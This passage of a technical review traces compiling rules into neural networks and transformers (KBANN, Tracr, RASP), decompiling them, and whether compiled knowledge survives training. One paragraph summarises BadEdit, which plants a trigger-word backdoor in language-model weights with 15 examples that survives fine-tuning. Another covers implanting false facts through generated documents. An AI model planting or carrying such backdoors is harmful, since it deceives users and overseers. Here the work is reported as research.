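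Weiss and colleagues used each program to work out how many layers and attention heads (units that each compute one attention pattern) a transformer would need, then trained ordinary transformers of that size instead of producing weights from the program. They predicted that reversing a string would take two layers with one head each. Transformers of this size averaged 99.9% accuracy, compared with 23.1% for those with one layer. For sorting, however, one layer was almost as good as the predicted two. Weiss and colleagues think these transformers took advantage of the small alphabet by counting how often each symbol occurs, since the output at every position can be computed from those counts. Training may therefore find a different way to solve a task from the one in a program written by a person.

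### From program to weights

Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, does produce weights. It works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values each sequence could contain. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length.
3. Translate each operation separately. Elementwise operations become feed-forward blocks, and each `select` with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
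4. Assign the blocks to layers, starting from the longest path between each block and the input. KBANN numbers its levels in the same way.
5. Give each sequence its own dimensions in the vectors, so that no two sequences overlap.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled sorting model has two attention layers and two feed-forward layers. The last layer does nothing and is there only because the two types must alternate.

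The translation from program to transformer is nearly exact. Attention always gives unselected positions some weight, but one that scores 20 below a selected position gets only about two billionths as much. Feed-forward blocks act as lookup tables for categorical variables and as piecewise-linear approximations of numerical functions.

Sorting also requires the first position to read later ones, which language models that generate text cannot do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) therefore defines RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP for transformers in which no position can read later ones.

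Later compilers use other source languages. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles a language based on production systems, the kind of program that Dolan and Smolensky had built from tensor products. In ALTA, a compiler from 2024, the programmer writes the feed-forward part as a set of rules. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), each rule becomes a single dimension of the weight matrices, much as each rule became one hidden unit in Hölldobler and Kalinke's network. A modified version of ALTA also uses a weight of −1 for a condition that must be false, as Hölldobler and Kalinke did.

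Tracr's output is not directly compatible with current language models. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), Tracr assumes biases in the feed-forward layers, absolute position numbers and no normalisation of the vectors, while many current models differ on all three. The paper's method compiles exact circuits into the weights of pretrained language models without training. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists similar projects, including a processor compiled into Qwen3.5-4B. The compiled programs are still small compared with the models that contain them. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) describes the field as limited in the scale of its programs and the variety of operations it can compile.

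Language models can also compile rules into networks, as in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*. One game-playing network in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) used 815 of its 20,486 weights, and its second-layer units behaved almost like on/off switches. But ordinary programs written by the same language models scored higher than the networks.

### Testing explanations on a known algorithm

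Researchers have many methods for explaining what a trained transformer does, but they usually cannot check the explanations because nobody knows the true algorithm. A compiled model makes checking possible because its algorithm is known. Lindner and colleagues report that Conmy and colleagues (2023) successfully used Tracr to evaluate a method for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour.

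Lindner and colleagues compiled a transformer from a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". They then compared two ways of reducing the transformer's vectors from 14 dimensions to eight. One was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The other was a matrix trained to preserve the model's output and the results of each layer. Because they knew the program, they could see that the trained matrix kept the variables the calculation needs and discarded the dimensions for irrelevant letters, while PCA did not separate the two. PCA could therefore mislead a researcher who used it to find the important variables in an unknown network.

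Passing a test on compiled models is weaker evidence than failing one. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar" because compiled weights differ from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr's models often have more layers than they need and far larger vectors than real transformers. Ordinary training would make the weights more realistic but could also change the algorithm, as happened when Lindner and colleagues compressed the sorting model.

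*InterpBench* (2024) aims to provide transformers that have realistic weights but still implement known algorithms. It contains 85 transformers trained to reproduce the circuits of Tracr models, with individual attention heads and feed-forward layers matched to their counterparts. One more is based on a circuit researchers had found in GPT-2, an early language model.

### Training a transformer that can be printed as a program

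Extraction is easy if the network can only learn what a program can express. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer in this way. Each attention head reads a fixed set of named variables and writes its result to a new one. In the basic type of head, each position attends to exactly one other position. Feed-forward layers are lookup tables.

Backpropagation cannot adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly, so Friedman and colleagues train a probability for each option and gradually shift nearly all of the probability onto one. They then keep the most likely option for each choice and print the network as a Python program. By design, the program gives the same answers as the final network, so its fidelity is 100%.

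They tested the method on the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used for RASP, with sequences of at most eight or 16 tokens. The best networks had one to three layers, with four or eight attention heads per layer. Accuracy exceeded 99% on five of the seven tasks, but was only 75.7% on listing tokens by frequency. Accuracy fell on longer inputs, and in the hardest setting the restricted networks were more than 50 percentage points less accurate than standard transformers.

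The method also worked on real data, a standard set of news articles in which the task is to label names of people, places and organisations. The program had an F1 score, which both missed names and false alarms lower, of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label.

The printed programs can be hard to understand. One that sorts up to eight tokens has about 300 lines, while the RASP version above has four. One attention head in the longer program checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues describe the programs as mixtures of sensible strategies and brittle heuristics.

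High test accuracy can hide such heuristics. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examined programs for nine tasks and found inputs on which some programs failed despite perfect scores on random tests. These errors could be traced in the code, an advantage over an ordinary network. Accuracy could also fall during training as the soft choices became discrete. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from another specially designed architecture, the Discrete Transformer.

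### Decompiling existing weights

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained one transformer to translate the weights of another into RASP. They generated about 533,000 random programs of five to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and used the pairs of weights and programs as training data. On 1,000 new models, the decompiler reproduced 26% of the programs exactly. A further 47% of its answers differed from the original but behaved in the same way, so 73% were functionally correct. (The abstract's figure of 30% for exact matches comes from an easier test, in which the decompiler always received the correct beginning of the program.)

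The 73% may overstate how well the decompiler recovers the steps of an algorithm. In a sample of 10,000 of the generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the data, so many test models probably computed a function that also appeared in training. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the models it decompiled, and it learned only from Tracr's sparse, orderly weights.

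Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with normally trained transformers instead. They first rewrote the network as an equivalent program in a RASP dialect, with a separate variable for each path information can take through the layers. The program grows exponentially with depth. On the task of finding the most frequent token in a string, a network with one layer of four heads became a program of 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

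They then remove every line that does not affect the network's answers, and replace learned matrices with simple operations where possible. The programs for both networks shrank to the same three lines, which calculate each token's share of the input, use the shares as scores and output the token with the highest score.

Huang and colleagues trained small networks resembling GPT-2, with one to four layers and vectors of 16 to 256 dimensions, on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They counted decompilation as successful if the program matched all of the network's scored predictions on at least 90% of inputs up to length 150. This is the fidelity measure used throughout rule extraction. At this threshold, a successful program can still differ from the network's predictions on up to one input in ten.

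For each task, Huang and colleagues selected the network that performed best on inputs longer than those in training. Decompilation succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a network generalised to longer inputs, and on nine of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule) where one did. It failed on the three tasks and three languages where no network generalised. They conclude that networks that generalise often contain short programs.

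They also trained ten networks per task with different random starting weights, which gives a better idea of the recovery rate:

| Task | Networks that generalised | Networks decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 0s or 1s | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Reversing, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
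| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |

The method decompiled 56 of the 80 networks. At least three of those 56 did not generalise, so the connection between generalising and being decompilable is strong but not perfect. Some failures to decompile also seem to come from the method itself. It worked for balanced brackets nested up to two, four or 12 deep, but not three. The depth-three network generalised perfectly, but it relied on layer normalisation, a rescaling of each vector that the method has to replace with a fixed linear operation.

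### The missing middle step

Compilation is now usually more exact than in KBANN, and extraction can work on networks that nobody compiled. But the purpose of the older cycle was to correct imperfect rules with real data, and that step is now mostly missing. A RASP program for sorting, for example, is already correct, so data could not improve it.

Several projects use training to help put a known computation into a transformer, but none of them uses data to find mistakes in a program. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on three tasks with an added penalty for departing from the attention patterns of a RASP program, and all three exceeded 99% accuracy. Tracr-Injection, a 2025 method described in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, uses gradient training to transfer a compiled program into a language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* reverses the order by training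 a small network first, then compiling that network's exact calculations into extra layers of a larger one.

Friedman and colleagues come closest to the full cycle of putting a program into a network, training it, and extracting a program. They train on news articles and print the trained network as a program, but they don't start from one. They also found that for many tasks a person could write a perfect program within their restrictions, but training failed to find one. Starting from a handwritten program, as KBANN did with expert rules, might therefore help.

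## Whether compiled knowledge survives training

Training a compiled network should correct the experts' mistakes and leave their correct rules alone. But backpropagation changes any weight if doing so reduces the error on the training examples, whether or not that weight came from a correct rule.

### Behaviour, weights and meaning

A rule can survive training in three senses. The network may still behave as the rule requires on the inputs the rule covers. The weights that encode the rule may stay close to their original values. And each unit may still represent the statement it was named after.

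Behaviour can survive when meaning does not. Take a very small promoter theory, with one input for each complete pattern:

```
minus-35 :- TTGACA.
minus-10 :- TATAAT.
promoter :- minus-35, minus-10.
```

KBANN connects both inputs to both hidden units. Suppose that after training the minus-35 unit requires both patterns, while the minus-10 unit accepts either one:

| TTGACA | TATAAT | minus-35, before | minus-35, after | minus-10, before | minus-10, after | promoter, before and after |
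|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network classifies every sequence as before, and rules extracted from its units would have a fidelity of 100%. But one of them would be `minus-35 :- TTGACA, TATAAT`, and a biologist reading it would wrongly conclude that the −35 site depends on letters 20 positions away.

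A network's behaviour can change even when its weights barely do. In the full promoter network, 57 of the 228 inputs are active at a time, and when a conjunction is satisfied, its unit's weighted input exceeds the bias by only 2. If each of the 57 active connections weakens by 0.04, which is 1% of the weight KBANN gives a condition, the sum falls by 2.28 and the unit switches off.

### What the early researchers observed

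Towell and Shavlik base their finding that unit meanings "usually are quite stable" on their own examination of trained networks, but *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* does not give the number of units that kept their meaning. Their accuracy tests cannot show whether meanings are stable, because the network in the table would pass them.

When the domain theory lacks a concept and training adapts an existing unit to cover it, the unit's name can become misleading. Towell and Shavlik point out that the network may also become less accurate, because correct rules have to change. Opitz and Shavlik, in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, likewise warn that training on an incomplete theory can corrupt correct rules.

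A network that Katz described in 1989 lost its original structure much faster. Katz also started from a knowledge base, apparently translated by hand, but he wanted to classify objects more quickly, not more accurately. His system built new connections that bypassed the intermediate steps. According to Towell and Shavlik, the network soon stopped resembling its rules, and nobody could read its corrections as rules for a later network. KBANN adds connections only between adjacent levels, so training cannot create such new shortcuts, though it can still change what the intermediate units detect.

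### Holding the weights in place

One protection is to penalise the network for moving away from the experts' weights. Towell and Shavlik experimented with adding this term to the error:

$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{(w_i - w_i^{\text{init}})^2}{1 + (w_i - w_i^{\text{init}})^2}$$

Here $w_i^{\text{init}}$ is a weight's value before training, and $\lambda$ sets how much the original rules count relative to the examples. The penalty for moving any one weight never exceeds $\lambda$. Removing a condition, which takes a weight from 4 to 0, adds a penalty of $0.94\lambda$. Reversing it, which takes the weight from 4 to −4, adds only slightly more, $0.98\lambda$. The penalty therefore allows a few drastic corrections, which is sensible if most of the experts' conditions are right and a few are badly wrong.

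It is much less effective against small changes spread over many connections. The table compares three ways of changing a unit's incoming weights by 4 in total:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| one weight by 4 | $0.94\lambda$ |
| four weights by 1 each | $2\lambda$ |
| 57 weights by 0.07 each | $0.28\lambda$ |

The last change incurs the smallest penalty, although it is twice as large as needed to switch off a satisfied conjunction when all 57 connections are active. Towell and Shavlik say that the penalty mainly makes trained networks easier to interpret and that it helped in Opitz and Shavlik's work, but they give no figures for its effect.

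The experiments on M-of-N extraction pulled weights towards zero instead of towards the rules. Towell and Shavlik, following a suggestion by Hinton, multiplied every weight by 0.99999 after each training example. This small decay accumulates. With 900 splice-junction examples and the maximum of 500 passes, it alone would reduce a weight of 4 to about 0.04. Training could stop much earlier, and the examples restore any weight that the task needs. But a condition that the examples rarely test lacks this support, and one reason for compiling rules was to include experts' knowledge of rare cases.

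Freezing protects compiled knowledge more firmly. KBANN freezes the E/I-stop unit in the splice-junction network because its rule is definitional. The unit still detects the same nine triplets after training, so it survives in all three senses. But the connection from E/I-stop to the boundary unit is not frozen. Training can reduce that weight to zero, and the network would then still detect stops correctly, but they would have no effect on the boundary unit. Freezing also requires the designer to know in advance which rules need no correction.

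RAPTURE, the network with certainty factors, also limits drift. According to Opitz and Shavlik, it starts with only the connections its rules specify and adds others one at a time, using information gain, the measure ID3 uses to choose its tests. It therefore does not start with hundreds of spare connections whose small changes can add up.

In 1993 Towell and Shavlik were also working on a version of KBANN that would alternate ordinary training with rounding the weights into a few clusters. They expected this to keep the network readable, so that a researcher could inspect its rules at any point during training.

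### Giving new knowledge its own units

If existing units change their meaning because the network has nowhere else to store a missing concept, adding units should protect them. Opitz and Shavlik's programs TopGen and REGENT both add units.

TopGen first trains the KBANN network and then uses the training examples to count, for each unit, how often it seems to be wrongly off and how often wrongly on. It adds units where the counts are high:

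| Existing unit | Wrongly off | Wrongly on |
|---|---|---|
| OR | add a new unit as another input, like an extra rule | put an AND unit above it, with a new unit as the other input |
| AND | put an OR unit above it, with a new unit as the other input | add a new unit as another input, like an extra condition |

The new units receive all the network's inputs, so they can learn any condition that a single unit can express. TopGen trains each enlarged network, returns it to a queue and then expands the best network in the queue. The original KBANN network is always kept inside the larger one. Opitz and Shavlik found that TopGen stopped improving after 10 to 30 networks.

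REGENT searches more widely with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks and combines the better ones. To combine two networks, it divides the hidden units of each into two sets, A and B, and builds one new network from the two A sets and another from the two B sets. Splitting the units at random would break up rules. REGENT therefore works down from the output and places each unit in set A with probability

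$$\frac{S_A}{S_A + S_B},$$

where $S_A$ is the total size, ignoring signs, of the unit's weights to units already in set A, and $S_B$ is the same total for set B. A unit with a weight of 4 to a unit in A and 0.1 to a unit in B goes to A 98% of the time, so the units of one rule usually stay together. REGENT also adjusts the biases of units that lose inputs, so that an AND unit still acts as AND.

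Opitz and Shavlik compared the programs on promoters, splice junctions and ribosome binding sites, another type of location in DNA. TopGen and REGENT each considered 500 networks:

| Problem | Hidden units: KBANN | Hidden units: TopGen | Hidden units: REGENT | REGENT's error reduction against KBANN | REGENT's error reduction against TopGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome binding sites | 18 | 42.1 | 70.1 | 12% | 10% |
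| Splice junctions | 21 | 28.4 | 32.4 | 22% | 17% |
| Promoters | 31 | 40.2 | 74.9 | 33% | 21% |

All of REGENT's improvements in the table were significant at the 95% level. The compiled rules still helped after hundreds of rounds of recombination and training. When Opitz and Shavlik started REGENT with random networks instead of variations on the KBANN network, its error rate rose from 4.2% to 5.1% on promoters, from 4.1% to 6.3% on splice junctions and from 8.2% to 9.7% on binding sites. When they mixed the two kinds, descendants of the KBANN network quickly replaced the random networks.

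This is good evidence that compiled knowledge continues to improve the network's behaviour, but Opitz and Shavlik measured accuracy and size, not whether the original units still detected what their names suggest. Error rates were only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points lower when rules were kept together during recombination than when they were split randomly, and none of these differences was significant. When Opitz and Shavlik inspected some of REGENT's networks, they found large parts that were unused or duplicated the work of other units. Rules extracted from such a network would probably be repetitive.

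In 1993, Fletcher and Obradovic took the idea of separate units further with a system that freezes the whole KBANN network and adds a layer of new units beside it. All of the experts' rules survive, including the wrong ones, because the new units can compensate for a mistaken condition but not remove it. Opitz and Shavlik report that TopGen did better than a similar design.

### When wrong rules persist: the MONKS problems

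Nobody knew the correct rules for the DNA problems, so Towell and Shavlik could not check whether training had produced them. They therefore also used two of the MONKS problems, artificial tasks for comparing learning programs. The data are 432 imaginary figures with six features: head shape, body shape, whether the figure is smiling, what it holds, jacket colour and whether it wears a tie.

In the matching problem, a figure belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. In the counting problem, it belongs if it has exactly two of six features: a round head, a round body, a smile, a sword in hand, a red jacket and a tie. Expressing this with plain conjunctions takes 15 rules of six conditions each, but M-of-N notation takes only one rule, "at least 2 but not at least 3". The 25 learning programs that Thrun and colleagues had already tested on these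 problems averaged 88.8% accuracy on matching and 76.3% on counting, compared with 50% and 67% for always answering "no".

Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules, compiled them into a network and measured how many examples it needed to recover. They removed conditions, added unnecessary ones and replaced correct conditions with unnecessary ones. For matching, they also negated conditions. For counting, they also changed the required number of true statements to exactly 1, 3, 4 or 5, or to at least 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. This gave five damaged theories for matching and 15 for counting.

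For each theory, they trained the network on a small sample and extracted rules with both SUBSET and the M-of-N method. They then tested the network and both sets of rules on all 432 figures. If any of the three made a mistake, they started again with a fresh copy of the network and a slightly larger sample. They stopped when all three made no mistakes or the sample included every figure, and repeated the procedure 25 times.

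The networks learned the matching problem from all five damaged theories. On the counting problem, they could not fit even the training examples for seven of the 15 theories. Towell and Shavlik say the networks failed on theories in which the researchers had swapped any condition, theories that required exactly 4 or 5 true statements, and theories that accepted $N$ or more. Taken literally, that covers at least eight theories, so either the count or one of the descriptions is slightly wrong.

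These failures surprised Towell and Shavlik because the damage to the theories was not severe. They had hoped a network with a misleading theory would learn as if it had none. A standard network with random starting weights reliably learned the counting problem from 47% of the figures, so the damaged theories were worse than no theory. They conclude that the networks were stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though a better solution exists.

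The theories that accept $N$ or more probably failed for a simpler reason. KBANN compiles such a rule into a single unit, and no single unit can solve the counting problem. If each false statement has a fixed alternative, such as a square head, the unit's average sum for figures with two true statements lies exactly halfway between its averages for figures with one and three. If the sum for every figure with two true statements exceeds the bias, the sum for some figure with one or three must exceed it too, so the unit cannot accept only the figures with two. Unless Towell and Shavlik added hidden units, training could not have succeeded from any starting weights.

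The theories that require exactly 4 or 5 do produce enough hidden units, so their failure is better evidence that wrong knowledge can persist. KBANN's weights may explain why. With the usual weight of 4, the unit for "at least 4" has a bias of 14. A figure with two true statements gives it a sum of 8, so it outputs 0.0025, and backpropagation multiplies any correction by a slope of about the same size. If the theory requires exactly 3, the unit for "at least 3" has a bias of 10, and the same figure produces an output of 0.12 and a slope of 0.105. The correction is about 40 times larger, which is consistent with networks recovering from "exactly 3" but not from "exactly 4".

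For the 13 theories that the networks recovered from, the M-of-N rules needed fewer examples than the network in all but one case. Networks that classified every training example correctly still misclassified other figures, so extraction again seems to have reduced overfitting. SUBSET usually needed more examples than the network. For one damaged version of the matching theory it never succeeded, although the network reliably learned the problem from half of the figures.

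The M-of-N method returned the original rules for four of the five matching theories, and the original rules plus some useless conditions for the fifth. On counting, it returned the correct rule whenever the network learned the problem. This success is partly a result of the procedure, since rules that classify all 432 figures correctly must be logically equivalent to the true theory. The more significant result is that the extracted rules had nearly the same form as the originals, with few extra conditions. When a network could not learn the problem, neither extraction method was likely to find the correct rules.

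### Facts edited into language models

Researchers can also write a single fact into a trained language model by calculating a change to its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a feed-forward weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k$ is the model's internal vector for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. Their method, ROME, finds a value $v$ that makes the model place the tower in Rome, then replaces the matrix with

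$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The vector $u$ depends on $k$ and on statistics of the keys in ordinary text, and it keeps the effect on other facts small. The added term is an outer product, as in Smolensky's tensor product binding, with the subject as the role and the new information as the filler.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a particular task, can disturb this in several ways. If it adds $D$ to the edited matrix and shifts the key by $\delta$, the matrix now returns

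$$(W' + D)(k + \delta) = v + W'\delta + D(k + \delta).$$

The edit survives only if the last two terms are small and the later layers still interpret $v$ as before.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*. They edited five language models with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit. They then fine-tuned the models, either by adjusting all the weights or with LoRA or DoRA, which train a small set of additional weights. Across 232 combinations of models, methods and data, fine-tuning weakened the edits, but the amount varied widely. AlphaEdit's edits decayed more than MEMIT's.

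Fine-tuning only the edited layers removed edits effectively. Surprisingly, fine-tuning only the other layers damaged more edits than fine-tuning the whole model. The formula suggests that an edit can fail even when its own matrix stays the same, because changes in earlier layers shift the key. Freezing one rule's units in a compiled network has the same weakness if the rule's conditions come from units that can still change.

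Edited facts resemble compiled rules in that a researcher calculates the weights instead of training them on examples. The subject acts as the condition and the new information as the conclusion. But an edited fact has no unit of its own, and it shares its matrix with many other facts. It also affects related conclusions less reliably. In KBANN, if a new way of deriving contact is added, every rule that has contact as a condition automatically uses it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested whether implanted facts carry over to related questions and withstand challenges. Direct edits to the weights did poorly, while training on many generated documents that treated the fact as true often worked. Even then, facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile.

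*BadEdit* (Li et al., 2024) edited the weights of language models to make them give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word appears, which is closer to a propositional rule than a fact about the Eiffel Tower is. The method needed only 15 examples, and the trigger still worked after further fine-tuning. One likely reason is that ordinary training data rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the response. If so, a compiled rule about rare cases could also last a long time, whether or not it is correct, unless weight decay or changes in other units remove it.

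### Training a compiled transformer

In Lindner and colleagues' compression experiment, training changed how a compiled transformer represented its variables, even though they trained only the compression matrix and left Tracr's weights unchanged.

The compressed sorting model remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the compiled model, even though training rewarded a match. The compiled model has a separate dimension for each possible rank of a number in the sorted list, while the compressed model appeared to represent rank as a quantity on a single scale. The program's rank variable had survived in a different encoding, so a researcher who checked only the original dimensions could wrongly conclude that the model no longer calculated it.

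## Why the approach faded as data and networks grew

Researchers still compile rules into networks, but this never became a standard way to build a classifier. By the 2010s, most people who wanted an accurate classifier trained a large network on a large data set without writing any rules. Researchers who used the method documented several of its weaknesses, but this doesn't prove that those weaknesses drove others away. For some likely causes, the evidence is only indirect.

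### Scarce rules and plentiful data

The compile-train-extract cycle needs a task with both usable rules and labelled examples to correct them, and few fields seem to have had both. Towell and Shavlik had no richer splice-junction rules to try, and the CILP++ and LBM experiments used no expert rules at all. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Garcez and Lamb (2020) say that the best way to combine networks and logic may depend on the availability of good data and knowledge, but they do not blame the field's slow progress on a shortage of suitable tasks. This explanation is inferred from a handful of projects, although Opitz and Shavlik did list several applications outside DNA.

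There is better evidence that the benefit of rules shrank as data grew. KBANN had a large lead with small training sets, but as the sets grew, the lead shrank on promoters and became a slight deficit on splice junctions. Those experiments stopped at a few thousand examples, so applying the result to modern data sets is again an inference, though later developments elsewhere support it. In a 2017 survey, Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues note that describing pictures in words had traditionally required databases of background knowledge and rule-based image processing. By then, networks trained on pictures and captions were doing this better without the databases or the rules.

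The same survey proposed combining networks for images with existing symbolic systems for text. Most text-processing systems relied on large hand-built resources such as WordNet, a database of word meanings, and Besold and his co-authors thought a network trained to replace one would be very difficult to maintain and check. Language models trained on ordinary text have since taken over most of the work those systems did, too.

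### Weaknesses the researchers documented

The restriction to propositional rules is well documented. In a 2015 summary of discussions at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues reported that first-order systems worked on small examples, but that attempts to make them useful in practice had so far failed. The 2017 survey described such systems as "severely limited in their scope and applicability", with no apparent straightforward way to improve them.

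Garcez and Lamb write that this limit to propositional logic prompted the work on Logic Tensor Networks, which put first-order rules into the error function instead of the network's structure. But the limit does not explain why other researchers chose deep learning. Garcez and Lamb consider deep networks essentially propositional too, yet these networks succeeded at image recognition. The limit also did not matter for KBANN's DNA tasks, which did not need variables.

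Another difficulty is that large networks spread concepts over many units. KBANN gives each concept its own unit, which Garcez and Lamb call a localist representation. If a network uses distributed patterns, as Smolensky's does, someone compiling a rule about contact has no single unit whose bias they can set. Ordinary training also doesn't keep variables in separate dimensions the way Tracr does.

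Garcez and Lamb conclude from the success of deep learning that distributed representations are better suited to training. This interpretation is reasonable, but it isn't based on a controlled comparison. They have more direct evidence that depth makes extraction harder. Researchers could extract rules from a single restricted Boltzmann machine fairly easily, but when they stacked several machines, the loss of accuracy could compound from layer to layer. For example, if each layer's rules were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the rules for five layers would all be right only 77% of the time.

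Extracting rules from large networks is also difficult. The Dagstuhl summary described large networks as a continuing challenge, and two years later the survey still listed rule extraction from "networks with thousands of neurones" as an open problem. Garcez and Lamb add that sound extraction normally takes exponential time, so researchers may have to settle for measuring fidelity. They concede that a large set of rules may be no easier to understand than a large network, although it can still show the steps behind an individual decision. They also complain that many newer explanation methods no longer measure fidelity. LIME, a popular method that explains one decision at a time, can have very low fidelity.

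The effort of extraction would not by itself have driven everyone away, since anyone who only wanted accurate answers could skip it. But once data had grown enough that rules no longer improved accuracy, the main remaining reason to compile them was readable output, which extraction could not reliably provide for large networks.

### Whether attention simply moved elsewhere

Garcez and Lamb put more weight on how science is organised. They blame the slow progress partly on differences in terminology, "preconceived opinion or perhaps idleness", and a reward system that favours work in separate communities. They also write that all the industrial interest of the previous ten years came from deep learning. If they are right, researchers may have studied compiled networks too little to know how well they could have worked.

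The timing gives this view some support. *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI* (Sheth and Thirunarayan, 2021) describes a second wave of AI in which data-driven methods replaced handcrafted knowledge, and *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* dates that wave from the 2010s. But the Dagstuhl summary describes the community that combined networks and logic as relatively small throughout the preceding two decades, so deep learning cannot be the only reason it stayed small.

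However, Garcez and Lamb base their explanation on their own experience, not on figures for funding or publications. As longstanding advocates of the approach, they also have a reason to prefer an explanation that does not blame the method. The attention deep learning received was also not fully independent of its performance, since companies invested in it largely because it was producing results.

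### Promoters and splice sites today

KBANN's own tasks offer a partial check, because biologists still need to find promoters and splice sites. SpliceAI, a well-known earlier tool for splice sites, is a deep network that makes a prediction for every letter of a DNA sequence but can process only about 10,000 letters at a time.

AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, takes a million letters of DNA as input. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) trained it on the human and mouse genomes to predict laboratory measurements along the DNA. These include where cells start copying a gene, which the promoter determines, and where they cut and join the RNA copy. AlphaGenome's predictions of where copying starts correlated with the measurements 15% more strongly, in relative terms, than those of ProCapNet, a specialised model.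 These results are for mammals, whereas KBANN's promoters came from a bacterium.

Evo 2 learns from DNA without any labels. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it to estimate how likely a DNA sequence is, much as a language model does with text. A mutation that makes a sequence much less likely probably damages something important. The larger version has 40 billion parameters. The journal version of the paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), puts the training data at 9 trillion base pairs (9.3 trillion in the preprint), nearly 50 million times as much DNA as the whole splice-junction set.

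| | KBANN on splice junctions | AlphaGenome | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | up to 3,190 labelled sequences | human and mouse genomes with laboratory measurements | 9.3 trillion unlabelled letters from all domains of life |
| Longest input | 60 letters | 1 million letters | 1 million letters |
| Output | one of three classes | 5,930 measurements for human DNA or 1,128 for mouse DNA | how likely the sequence is |
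| Biological knowledge built in | experts' rules, as units and weights | choice of measurements, and a component that pairs the two ends of an intron | choice of genomes, with extra weight on regions around genes |

Neither of the newer models starts from rules about which DNA letters mark a splice site or a promoter. Their designers still use biology, but mostly to choose the data and the general structure of the network. For example, AlphaGenome's training includes DNA read from the opposite strand, because either strand can carry a gene.

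Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome performed best on six of seven tests of whether a mutation affects splicing. On the seventh, which used laboratory measurements of rare mutations, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.54 for a specialised model called Pangolin and 0.49 for SpliceAI. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged mutations that disrupt splicing, and recall is the share of disruptive mutations that the model flags. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of disruptive mutations in the test.

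AlphaGenome's score of 0.51 can't be compared directly with KBANN's error rate of about 6%, because the score is not the percentage of correct predictions and the tasks differ. KBANN classified short sequences, half of which had a boundary exactly in the middle. A model that scans a genome has to find rare sites among vastly more other positions. KBANN wrongly reported a boundary in 4.6% of the "neither" sequences. At that rate, scanning a million letters would produce about 46,000 false boundaries. Predicting the effect of a single changed letter is different from both of these tasks.

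Even so, the results show that a network can now learn these patterns without compiled rules. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations*, Robert Goldstone, head of genomics at the Francis Crick Institute, says that AlphaGenome does exceptionally well on tasks that one might expect to follow rigid, grammar-like rules, such as splice-site prediction.

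Evo 2 also learned which triplets count as stops, a rule that KBANN's designers had frozen. Their list (TAA, TAG and TGA) was correct for primate genes, but some organisms use different stops. Brixi and colleagues inserted different stop triplets into genes from several species and measured how much each one reduced the likelihood Evo 2 assigned to the sequence. The model distinguished the standard code from those of mycoplasma bacteria, which use only TAA and TAG as stops, and certain ciliates, which use only TGA. It needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA to recognise the ciliate code. It also responded to mutations in ribosome binding sites. Recognising these sites was the third DNA problem on which Opitz and Shavlik had tested REGENT.

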